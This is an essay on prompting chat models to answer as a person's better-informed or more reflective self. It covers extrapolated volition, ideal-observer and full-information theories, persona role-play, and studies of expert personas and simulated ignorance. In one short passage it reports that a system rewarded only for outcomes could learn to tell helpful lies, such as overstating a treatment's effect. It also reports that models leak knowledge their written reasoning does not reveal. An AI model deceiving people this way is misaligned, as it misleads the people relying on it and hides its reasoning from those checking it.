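# Prompting a language model to answer as a person's better-informed or more reflective self

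## What extrapolated volition is and what a persona prompt does

A large language model is a program that continues text, and companies offer versions that hold conversations. People who use these chat models often give them a persona, which is a short description of somebody with an instruction to answer as that person would. A user can also tell the model to answer as the person would if she knew more, had thought for longer, or had become who she hopes to be. The answer reads like advice from the person's better self. How far anyone should treat it as such advice depends partly on what a better-informed or more reflective self would be, which is an old philosophical question, and partly on what a language model does with a description of a person.

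Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if her knowledge, thinking and character were improved in certain ways. Each improvement, such as knowing more or being more consistent, is an idealizing condition. The term "extrapolated volition" comes from a 2004 essay on artificial intelligence, but moral philosophers had used similar ideas for decades, mostly to explain what makes an act right or a thing good for someone.

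Ana is an invented example. She wants to know how much of her income she should give to charity, and five lines describe her:

- She gives 1% of her income to charity.
- She thinks charities waste most of the money they get.
- Her family comes first.
- She would ruin a good coat to save a drowning child.
- She wishes she were more generous.

Someone who would lose a coat to save a child in front of her could apparently spend the price of a coat on a child further away. In her second line, Ana resists that step because she doubts that the money would arrive. Whether she would give therefore depends largely on a factual belief, which may be wrong.

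### The 2004 proposal, clause by clause

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky (2004) considered what goal a machine far more intelligent than people should have, if someone could build one and make it pursue a chosen goal. He distrusted every short list of moral rules because the programmers might get the list wrong and leave no way to undo the mistake. He proposed that the machine work out what humankind would want under better conditions, and start from that.

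In Yudkowsky's basic example, Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his volition. A helper who knows where the diamond is and hands over box A has followed the request without helping. The extrapolation here is so small that it is easy to miss, because the Fred who knows the diamond is in box B is almost exactly the Fred of today.

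That is the first clause, "knew more". One fact changes, and the choice changes with it.

The second is "thought faster". Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought, with no new facts, he would see and prefer a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky uses the phrase to mean thinking better as well as thinking for longer, and admits that this choice is arbitrary.

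Yudkowsky illustrates the third clause, "were more the people we wished we were", with a story about a planned murder. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The machine inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up his stated reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With the hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The machine can read Fred's motives and their history, and it predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he gives up the religious beliefs that first came with it. For Ana, the model has only a sentence saying that she wishes she were more generous. It must infer her aspirational self, the person she wishes to become as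 she herself conceives it, from that sentence.

The fourth clause is "had grown up farther together." People change by living and arguing with one another, so Yudkowsky wanted the machine to model their interactions, or at least those worth modelling, rather than forecast what each person would become alone. He suggests that it might skip trash-talk television. This clause is the hardest to apply to one person, because Ana would need companions to grow up with, and whoever wrote the prompt would have to choose them.

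Further clauses deal with how the machine should use the result. The word "coherent" in the title refers to agreement between people, not consistency within one mind. That agreement is weighted by how strong and how settled people's wishes are, so a firm preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a confused one of 60%. Another clause has the machine check, before it extrapolates anything, which of his desires Fred would want it to count. Ana, for example, might want it to count both her wish to be generous and her suspicion of charities, or only her wish to be generous.

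Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolation can go bad. Spread is unpredictability. For example, a hunter-gatherer who spent years learning enough to design an artificial intelligence might arrive at any of several designs, depending on how those years went. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, at medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. If the extrapolation told Ana to give 2% through a charity that publishes its accounts, she might agree after a short explanation. If it told her to give 40%, the distance would be at least medium.

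The machine is supposed to become more cautious as distance increases. A remote future self may veto something that people would come to regret, but it carries much less weight when recommending a specific act that nobody today can see the point of. When spread and muddle grow too large, the machine must leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. A chat model has no such rule built in for questions about Ana, and it will usually give a figure anyway.

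Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for one person helping another. He says nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people do it badly and because they enjoy running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky exempts his imagined superintelligence from this limit. A chat model that advises Ana from five lines looks much more like the human helper, at least in being likely to extrapolate badly.

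### Relatives in moral philosophy

The best-known idealized judge in ethics is Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who is no particular person. In a 1952 paper, Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all vividly. According to *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth thought that any plausible account of such a being would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects there that this leaves us unable to tell how the observer would react or why we should care. Kawall (2006) answers the first objection in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. He argues that the theory explains what rightness consists in, and that people can use it without imagining omniscience if they can reliably predict the observer's reactions,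 just as a zoologist can predict a bat's behavior without being able to echolocate. By that standard, a language model would need only a good record of predictions, though it is hard to see how anyone would check that record against an observer who does not exist. The ideal observer also has no tie to Ana. It might well approve of her putting her family first, but it would approve of the same conduct in anyone in her position.

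Richard Brandt's test keeps the particular person and changes the information she considers. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, describes the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy in his 1979 book. The person confronts a desire with the relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable moment, and the desire is rational if it would survive. Brandt allowed only facts and logic, and excluded the prestige of an adviser, rewards and punishments, artificially induced moods and all evaluative language. Someone could show Ana figures on charity spending, but could not tell her what a generous woman would do. An instruction to answer as a "wiser" Ana breaks this rule because "wiser" is evaluative. Sennett complains that the test depends entirely on how the person would in fact respond, so an alcoholic's craving is rational if it outlasts every fact. Brandt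 accepted that desires learned firmly enough in childhood could also pass. This result is awkward for a theory of rationality, but the test does keep the answer tied to the person, which anyone trying to predict Ana would want.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has full information about himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them unappealing. The distinction matters because A+ needs no more information, while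 A may badly need some. A fully informed Ana would never spend an evening reading charity accounts, but she might want the present Ana to. Railton concedes in a note that so much information may disturb the psychology it was meant to reveal. Objections to his account continue, and a recent one is Zhuang (2025), *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

John Rawls asked for much less idealization in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He starts from competent judges, who need only normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and of the case, an open mind, and enough imagination to weigh other people's interests as if they were their own. Their considered judgments are those they make after careful inquiry, with confidence, with nothing to gain or fear from the outcome, and in agreement with what other competent judges decide in similar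 cases. Actual people can meet these conditions. Ana's judgment on her own question doesn't qualify, though, because the money is hers, and neither does her verdict on the drowning child, because Rawls excludes hypothetical cases. He also insists that nobody may define a competent judge by the conclusions the judge reaches, because the agreement of competent judges would then be no evidence for a principle. A prompt that describes the better Ana as the one who gives more makes the same mistake, because it fixes her answer in advance.

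### How a chat model plays a person

Putting any of these ideas into a prompt does not guarantee that the model carries them out. Yudkowsky illustrates the general point with a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves, which would not be extrapolating Fred's volition even if the inventor called it that.

An early and still useful account of what happens instead comes from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given all the tokens so far:

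P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ)

The system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If the text opens with a description of a character, the most likely continuation is something that a person fitting the description would say. For a persona to work, the model only has to infer a character from the prompt and continue in that character.

The model has no information about Ana beyond the five lines in the prompt. If asked whether she would rather support a local hospital or a vaccination programme abroad, it will still answer, although none of those lines bears directly on the question. It fills the gap from its training text, which Shanahan and colleagues describe as a vast stock of characters and plots from novels, biographies, interviews and news. Some of these guesses may be quite accurate, because people who share Ana's views on charities may share other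 views as well. But they are guesses about people like Ana as they appear in writing. Stock plots can also influence the answers. Shanahan and colleagues give the examples of the rejected lover and the machine that turns on its makers, both of which a model will play if the conversation leads in that direction. The old story of the miser who becomes generous could influence its answers about Ana in the same way.

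The model also doesn't settle on one Ana at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player of twenty questions who never chose an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. When a model plays this way, regenerating the reply that reveals the object will sometimes produce a different object that fits equally well. (The paper mentions that a model could commit to one choice by writing private notes before answering, which many current chat models can do.) Similarly, several different Anas fit the five lines, and a single reply samples one of them. Asking twenty times would show how much the answers vary, but that variation measures how loosely the prompt fixes a character, not how unsure a real Ana would be.

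Chat models also have a character of their own, which developers make friendly, helpful and polite. They do this partly through hidden instructions and partly through fine-tuning, which is further training of the raw model, often on human ratings of its replies. So when a model receives Ana's description, it already has habits of speech and perhaps a settled way of talking about charity. It is uncertain how completely her habits will replace the model's. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about raw models and called the effect of fine-tuning on their picture "unclear". Developers have done far more fine-tuning since 2023, so the account is a safer guide to how a persona gets started than to whether it takes over.

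### Ana's two prompts

A baseline prompt has the model answer as the person is now. For Ana it could run:

> Ana gives 1% of her income to charity. She thinks charities waste most of the money they get. She puts her family first. She would ruin a good coat to save a drowning child. She wishes she were more generous. Answer as Ana would today: what percentage of your income should you give to charity, and why?

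An idealized-self prompt keeps all of this and adds one or more idealizing conditions. With "knew more" as the only addition, the last sentence becomes:

> Answer as Ana would if she knew the relevant facts about how charities spend their money: what percentage of your income should you give to charity, and why?

This wording has the better-informed Ana speak for herself. A version closer to Railton would have her say what she wants the present Ana to do.

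Suppose the first prompt yields 1% and the second 5%. The shift is the difference between the two answers, here four percentage points plus any change in the reasons. Either of two processes could produce these percentages. The model may have replaced Ana's belief about waste with a more accurate one and still answered as a woman who puts her family first. Or the words "if she knew the relevant facts" may have led it to answer as a well-read, conscientious character who gives 5% regardless of the persona in the prompt.

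## Turning an idealizing condition into an instruction

The words "if she knew more" don't specify what the model should do. Yudkowsky had the same problem on a larger scale. He writes that nobody has a display on the back of the neck that shows their volition, so someone has to choose a procedure that takes information about Fred, adds what the machine knows, and produces an account of what Fred would want. He calls this procedure the dynamic and describes its inner workings only as "something complicated". In Ana's case, the dynamic is the prompt plus whatever the model does with it. The prompt's writer controls only the wording, and can word the same condition in three different ways.

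### Describe, supply or run

To describe a condition, the writer states that the improvement has already happened:

> You are Ana. [Her five lines.] You now know all the relevant facts about how charities spend their money. What percentage of your income should you give to charity, and why?

Turning an idealizing condition into an instruction is the easiest method, and it works grammatically for any condition, even "you are now a thousand times cleverer". It is weak for the same reason, since the model can write like someone who knows about charities without recalling any facts about them. It may quote spending figures, or it may write that it has looked into the matter carefully and then name a percentage. "All the relevant facts" can also mean only the facts the model has, so if the model is wrong about charities, the better-informed Ana will be wrong too. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated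 volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the 2004 proposal, makes this limit explicit by asking what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

To supply a condition, the writer puts into the prompt the thing that the improved person would have. The figures here are invented:

> You are Ana. [Her five lines.] You have just read the audited accounts of a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Of every €100 it received last year, it spent €86 on nets and delivery, €9 on staff and offices, and €5 on fundraising. What percentage of your income should you give to charity, and why?

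When the prompt supplies the facts, anyone can see which ones the model received. But the writer chooses them, and a writer who wanted a higher percentage could pick facts about the best-run charity in the country. This method also works only for what can be written down, such as facts, arguments or a record of Ana's past donations, so it can't supply a trait like patience.

*On the limits of idealized values* describes two invented people who are mistaken about what they value. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by aliens. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but her passion really comes from another desire. One sentence could tell Alfred what he is missing, but Betty needs knowledge about herself that someone would have to discover before writing it down. Ana could be like either of them, and her five lines don't settle which. If she holds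 back because she believes charities waste money, the accounts should change her mind, but if waste is only her excuse for keeping the money, she will read the accounts and find another excuse.

To run a condition, the writer has the model go through the steps that the improved person would take:

> You are Ana. [Her five lines.] List your reasons for staying at 1% and your reasons for giving more. Compare each with what you believe about the drowning child and about your family. Revise any reason that conflicts with a belief you hold more firmly. Then state a percentage.

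These steps are a crude form of reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. The model then generates its final answer from text that includes the list and the comparison. A reader can also see how the model seems to have reached the percentage, although it may have written the steps to fit a figure it would have given anyway.

A writer can combine the methods, for instance by supplying the accounts and then running the comparison. But if describing "knew more" produces an answer of 8% for Ana and supplying the accounts produces 3%, the condition alone doesn't determine an answer, so anyone who reports what a better-informed Ana would give should also report how they informed her.

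### Measuring the shift

Let A(p, q, c) be the percentage that a model gives when it answers question q as person p under idealizing condition c, and let A(p, q, 0) be its answer to the baseline prompt. Both vary from run to run. The shift is the difference between their averages:

S(p, q, c) = E[A(p, q, c)] − E[A(p, q, 0)]

E stands for the average over an unlimited number of runs. In practice someone runs each prompt n times and subtracts one average from the other. The standard error, which measures how far this estimate is likely to be from the true shift, is

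√((s₁² + s₀²) / n)

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the answers to the idealized-self prompt and the baseline prompt.

Suppose twenty baseline runs average 1.4% with a standard deviation of 1, and twenty idealized runs average 4.4% with a standard deviation of 3. The estimated shift is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.7, so the true shift probably lies between 1.6 and 4.4 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, a user who ran each prompt only once would find the better-informed Ana giving less than the present Ana about one time in six, and would wrongly conclude that reading accounts makes her less generous.

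An average can also mislead by hiding disagreement between runs. If half the idealized runs give 1% and half give 10%, the average is 5.5%, which no run gave. This disagreement resembles what Yudkowsky calls spread, which he says idealization can increase or reduce. It might reduce spread for someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. The range of answers under each prompt is therefore worth recording along with the average.

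The same formula can be applied to the reasons if someone counts how many answers mention each one. If 17 of 20 baseline answers mention waste and 4 of 20 informed answers do, the shift for that reason is −65 percentage points. The count of reasons may be more informative than the percentage, because the accounts are supposed to affect Ana's giving through her belief about waste.

Running one prompt repeatedly accounts only for randomness in the model's sampling. Replacing "relevant facts" with "key facts" might change the answer as much as the idealizing condition does, so the writer should also try several wordings while keeping the model, the profile and the order of the lines the same. Some services let users switch off most of the randomness, which makes the answers agree but doesn't show whether another wording would change them. Even if Ana's answer shifts reliably, the shift may not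 depend on anything about Ana, which is why tests for a wisdom stereotype compare the shifts of different people.

### Which clauses fit in a prompt

Yudkowsky wrote his clauses for a machine that can inspect minds. With only Ana's five lines, some of them translate much better than others.

| Clause | Describe | Supply | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | "You know how charities spend their money" | The accounts | Have the model look up the accounts, if it can search |
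| "Thought faster" | "You have thought about this for a year" | Arguments that a year of thought might produce | List, compare, revise |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | "You are now as generous as you wish to be" | Only Ana's own account of that person | Imagine the change in small steps and check each against her wish |
| "Had grown up farther together" | No | No | No, because it needs several people who change one another |
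| "Where the extrapolation converges" | No | No | Only outside the prompt, by repeating runs and keeping what recurs |
| "Where our wishes cohere" | No | No | No, because it compares many people's wishes |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | "Ignore any desire you would want to leave out" | Ana's own list of the desires that should count | Have her choose which desires count, then answer from those |
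| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | No | No | Loosely, if the idealized Ana rewrites the prompt and the model starts again |

If a writer adds "after years of talking this over with others" to Ana's prompt, the model will play one woman who remembers conversations that never happened. To follow the clause about growing up together, the writer would need several profiles and a simulation in which each persona could change the others. That may be worth trying, but the result would describe the group rather than Ana.

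The clause about the people we wish we were poses a different difficulty, because a prompt can describe a generous Ana in a few words, but only Ana can say what she means by "generous." She may mean giving more money or being more patient with her mother.

### Advice or example

The prompt writer also has to decide whether the better Ana should say what she would do herself or what she would want the present Ana to do. Railton and Michael Smith both chose the second option, advice. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* gives Smith's reasons. Smith separates the ideal self's perspective, from which the options are evaluated, from the circumstances in which the actual person has to act.

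His example is a squash player with a bad temper. If this man goes to shake hands after losing a match, he will lose control and hit his opponent. His fully rational self is calm, and would walk over and shake hands. The actual player would hit his opponent if he copied his rational self, but that self, who knows about the temper, would advise him to stay away.

The same split can produce opposite answers for Ana. Suppose a sixth line in the profile records that she means to donate every month but forgets whenever money is tight. She wonders whether to set up an automatic monthly transfer.

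> **Example:** You are Ana, now as generous as she wishes to be. Would you set up an automatic monthly transfer to charity?

> **Advice:** You are Ana, but as generous as she wishes to be. Would you want the present Ana to set up an automatic monthly transfer to charity?

The generous Ana can reasonably say no to the example prompt, because she gives without any reminder and likes to decide each month where the money will do most good. She should say yes to the advice prompt, because the present Ana will otherwise give nothing in an expensive month. The original question about a percentage can also have two answers. The generous Ana might give 15% of her income and still advise the present Ana to start at 5%, knowing that the present Ana would resent a larger sum and soon stop.

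Taking the example when the situation calls for advice is one form of the conditional fallacy, which Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, identified in the work of several philosophers, including Rawls's definition of "good" and some versions of the ideal observer theory. The fallacy threatens any account with this form, as Suikkanen sets it out:

X is F if and only if, and just because, if X were in circumstances C, then X would be G.

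The trouble comes when putting X in circumstances C changes X. A shy chameleon, for example, might be green when alone but turn red whenever anyone looks at it. If "red" means "would look red to normal observers", the chameleon is red even while it is alone and green. On Robert Johnson's 1999 definition, quoted in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015), the mistake is to overlook how the thing to be explained depends on the two halves of the "if … then" sentence. The "if" half may make the "then" half impossible.

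Full information can make a reason disappear in this way. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson, 2003) discusses what David Sobel calls fragile reasons, which are reasons a person has but their ideal self lacks. Sobel imagines a food with such a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried it once and never want it again. A man who hasn't tasted it has a reason to try it, but his ideal self, who has tasted it, doesn't. Present Ana's reason to read the charity's accounts is also fragile, and an example prompt wouldn't elicit it.

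Robertson adds that an ideal adviser may not need to know everything. It might be enough to notice that the person is ignorant of something important. This would suit a chat model well. An adviser who knows only that Ana has never checked her belief about waste can tell her to check it, so the model doesn't have to invent any figures.

Advice prompts also have problems, especially if they stage a conversation. Kate Manne holds that someone has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. Hyun objects with the case of Ms. Introvert, who is lonely and has an excellent reason to phone an old friend. Any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to her ideal adviser she has no wish to phone anyone. Manne's defence is that a very short conversation is sometimes enough. A man about to drink petrol that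 he believes is gin can learn that he is wrong about what is in the glass, and that he should find out, before the adviser tells him what it is. Hyun accepts this for the petrol case, but even the briefest exchange tires Ms. Introvert. If a prompt has the present Ana talk to her idealized self and then records what the present Ana wants, the conversation may likewise have removed the reason it was meant to reveal.

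The adviser may also fail to put her own tastes aside. Railton grants that A+ may be psychologically unable to do this completely. A generous Ana might recommend 15% because giving makes her happy. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert defends the adviser model by arguing that a more rational version of someone stays so close to that person's psychology that her advice can only yield reasons connected to the person's own motives. This may be true of an adviser who is really a version of Ana. But the language model bases its adviser on only a few lines about her, so the prompt's writer should state what the advice must respect, such as her income, her family and her bad memory for donations.

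Other people need to stay the same too, as a charity example in Suikkanen illustrates. In Nicholas Southwood's theory, an act is wrong if perfectly rational people, deliberating together, would agree to a code that forbids it. In one revised version, these people decide what rules they would live by if they were in our actual circumstances, where most affluent people give very little. Southwood thinks they would agree to give little as well, while Suikkanen thinks they would agree to give vastly more. Neither amount is right for their own world, where everybody does what they should, so each person able to pay would need to give only an equal share of the total required to end extreme poverty.

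If the model imagines a better Ana among equally improved neighbours, it may recommend that she give a modest share, even though her actual neighbours give almost nothing. Adding a sentence to the advice prompt saying that only Ana has changed can prevent this.

### Which parts of the answer anyone can check

Even a carefully worded prompt gives the user a percentage with no obvious way to check it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that part of the problem is easier than it looks. They oppose training AI systems to match people's combined preferences, and want developers to start from fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Like Yudkowsky, they would rather aim at what people aspire to than at what they choose. But they object that his proposal still defines correctness by what people would want, so nobody can apply it without solving the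 whole problem of extrapolation.

"Knew more" and "thought faster", however, presuppose accuracy and competence, and Kazeev and Phan point out that both can be tested today. People can compare a system's confidence with how often its forecasts come true. They can judge its business plans by whether the businesses survive, using measures chosen in advance, rather than by whether the client liked the plan.

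The claims in the model's answer to Ana differ in how they can be checked. If the model writes that a charity spends €86 of every €100 on nets, she can look at the accounts. If it claims that people with automatic transfers give more over a year than people with good intentions, a researcher can compare what the two groups give. If it claims that a better-informed Ana would want to give 5%, nobody can check by asking her, because that version of Ana doesn't exist.

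The check on competence covers only part of Ana's question. Kazeev and Phan accept that someone must choose the outcome before anyone can score the advice, and they leave that choice to the user. Advice about education, for example, could be scored on earnings or on autonomy. Ana's question, though, is largely about which outcome to choose. If she wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible per euro, a researcher could score the advice she received. But she wants to do right by her family and by strangers, and she is asking how to weigh them.

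Asking the real Ana what she would give if her belief about waste turned out to be false comes closer to testing what she wants. Kazeev and Phan call such questions an improvement on ordinary feedback, but only a partial one, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers. Ana may also be wrong about herself. Still, if she says she would stay at 1% and the model's answer is 5%, there should be some reason for the difference beyond the accounts.

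A system that developers reward only for good outcomes could learn to tell helpful lies, such as overstating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan rule out such lies even if idealized people would approve of them. This matters for supplied facts because an exaggerated figure for what €50 does would probably raise Ana's percentage, and the formula for the shift would not distinguish that rise from one produced by true accounts. The facts therefore have to be checked separately before the shift can count as evidence about her.

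The paper also notes that human raters who lack expertise tend to reward fluency, confidence and length, so training on their ratings can make a model seem more competent than it is. A model told that Ana knows all the relevant facts could therefore respond with confident prose and no additional facts. This is an inference from how such training works, and the paper doesn't test personas, but it is a reason to supply the facts wherever someone can find them, rather than only telling the model that Ana knows them.

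### Whether there is a volition to find

A more basic objection is that extrapolation has no common goal to discover. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, read Yudkowsky as assuming that humanity has a hidden common goal, and that moral disagreements therefore come from misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. Leibo and colleagues think many disagreements go deeper. They follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that people have the whole of their culture's morality at once, rather than building it on top of a thin universal one. Breaking a local rule can feel as bad to them as breaking one that every culture shares. Societies survive these differences because they have laws, courts and customs for settling conflicts,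 and Leibo and colleagues would rather improve those than search for a common objective.

Other parts of the theory make it doubtful that even Ana, by herself, has a volition. Leibo and colleagues model a person as completing patterns, much as a language model does, guided by what is appropriate to the company and the place, so people behave differently with friends than at the office. If Ana says 1% to her sister and 5% to a colleague who runs marathons for charity, there may be no fact about which is her real view, and so no single starting point for the extrapolation.

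Leibo and colleagues also deny that there is one correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts. Many communities distrust long chains of hypothetical argument, partly because such arguments can hide self-serving motives. The prompt that has Ana list, compare and revise is open to this objection because it treats one style of reasoning as the way an improved person thinks, when a different Ana might pray or ask her mother.

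Part of this can be answered from Yudkowsky's own text. His machine acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leaves other matters open, so he doesn't need to assume that they agree on everything. But if they rarely agreed, the machine would do very little.

For a single person, the best reply is Railton's, and it doesn't need a hidden wish. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie, his dehydrated traveller, because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, wants him to drink them because of those facts, and his wanting it doesn't make them good. Railton also observes that people usually think there are definite answers about how a small change in belief would affect what someone wants. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can consist of many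 small ones, so there might also be a definite answer about what the fully informed self would want, provided that the order of learning doesn't affect the result. Railton admits that this is "a big 'if'". If the fully informed self found several sets of wants equally appealing, Railton would conclude that several things were equally good for the person.

This reply is much stronger for small changes than for large ones. Whether Ana would give more if she learned that one charity wastes little is an ordinary question about her, and a friend might well get it right. Whether she would give more after learning everything depends on Railton's condition about order, which nobody can test on her because she can't forget the accounts and read them again after the philosophy. A writer can give a model the same facts in ten different orders and compare the shifts in its answer. If the shifts differ,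 the cause could be how models handle long prompts rather than anything about Ana, but either way the writer should give her the range instead of one percentage.

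## Knowing more

A prompt writer can tell the model that the person knows more, or give it the facts. Researchers have tested the first approach many times, but for a different purpose, because people often tell a model that it is an expert, hoping for more accurate answers.

### Telling the model that it is an expert

In an early study (2024), Zheng and colleagues found that such labels changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions only slightly, and that it was hard to predict which labels would help (summarised in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, 2026).

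In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested expert personas on nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compared each persona with the same model given no persona, using 21,575 questions across 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some of the experts had a broad field, such as history, and others had a field chosen to fit the question, such as Minoan civilization. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona did no significant harm in 78% to 100% of tasks, but it didn't often help. Llama-3.1-70B never did significantly worse with the tailored experts, but as an expert in a fairly narrow field it improved on only 37% of tasks. With experts in the narrowest fields, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

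One study varied the persona's education across six levels, from "uneducated" to graduate. Each step up added about 0.7 percentage points to accuracy, or roughly 3.5 points across the whole range. Real people at the two ends would surely differ by far more.

Details irrelevant to the task sometimes affected accuracy more than expertise did. Giving the persona a name or a favourite colour cut accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure overstates the usual drop, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues recorded only the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task. Still, anyone measuring Ana's shift should also test how much renaming her changes the answer. A two-point shift from "knowing more" means very little if calling her Larissa also changes the answer by two points.

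Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas harmed factual recall. They tested six models, partly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out that two dice total at least 3 with probability 35/36. When asked to answer as a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3, although there is only one.

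The same personas improved scores on some open-ended tasks that another model graded out of ten. Scores rose by 0.60 in science and engineering and by 0.65 in extracting information from a text, but fell by 0.65 in coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to format and tone. The science persona added no facts, but it produced a structured layout that the grader rated higher. These results support the suspicion that telling a model Ana is informed may improve its prose but not its facts.

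The two studies disagree about how much harm an expert persona does, perhaps because they used different models and descriptions. Neither found a dependable gain in knowledge. Both mostly tested models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the size of these effects in the newest systems is uncertain.

Ana's case also differs from these experiments in its baseline. They compare an expert with the plain model, which can already use whatever it knows, whereas the better-informed Ana is compared with a baseline Ana who knows less. If the baseline Ana is ignorant of the facts, adding "You know the facts" could produce a real shift by returning the model to its usual level of knowledge, without making it more accurate than the plain model.

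### Letting the model recall the facts first

A prompt writer who lacks the relevant facts can get them from the model before asking it to play a person. Yu, An and Schubert (2024), in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, tested this with two copies of the same model. They asked the first copy for information relevant to a question, then added its reply to the question they gave the second. Averaged over three models, the second copy scored 79.8%, 77.8% and 85.8% on three sets of common-sense questions, about five points better than a single copy that reasoned step by step. On the last set, though, asking the question directly worked just as well.

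For Ana, the first prompt would have no persona in it:

> List the facts that matter most for deciding whether charities waste the money they receive. Don't recommend anything.

The writer would check the list, correct it and paste it into the idealized-self prompt. Because the model recalls the facts before it is given a role, the persona can't interfere with that recall. The gain in accuracy may be smaller today than in 2024, because many current models write long notes before they answer. The list is still useful because it replaces the claim that Ana is informed with specific facts that someone can dispute.

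### Whether the baseline Ana is ignorant enough

The shift also depends on how little the present Ana knows. The same model plays both Anas, and its training text included a great deal about charities. Suppose that learning the facts would change the real Ana's answer by T percentage points, and that a fraction λ of this change has already leaked into the baseline. The measured shift is then

S = (1 − λ)T

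If Ana would give 1% now and 5% once informed, T is 4 points. With λ at 0.5, the model's version of present-day Ana gives 3%, so the writer measures a shift of only 2 points.

Early evidence of such leaks comes from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), in which Aher and colleagues had models play participants who answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. Half of the questions came from a study of 52 people, whose guesses varied. In the most extreme case, a majority of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and found more of it in models that were larger and better trained to do what people want.

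The problem persists in much newer models. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had models take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, and told them that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 got 68.7% of the answers right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%. Random guessing got 37.8%, yet the spread of its scores was more like the pupils' than any model's was. Balog and Bakken came closer to the real results by limiting how many statements from the text the model could keep when it answered, instead of asking it to ignore information.

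A reading test measures a skill, and the answers were in the text. Forecasting comes closer to testing knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions about future events and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. For some questions the outcome came before the end of the models' training, so they had probably read about it, and for others it came later. Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score:

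(p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A model that had set its later knowledge aside would score equally well on both groups of questions. The instruction removed only 48% of the difference in scores.

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training but not GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have known about. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the leak. In models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning stayed within the cutoff date, yet those models leaked more than the others.

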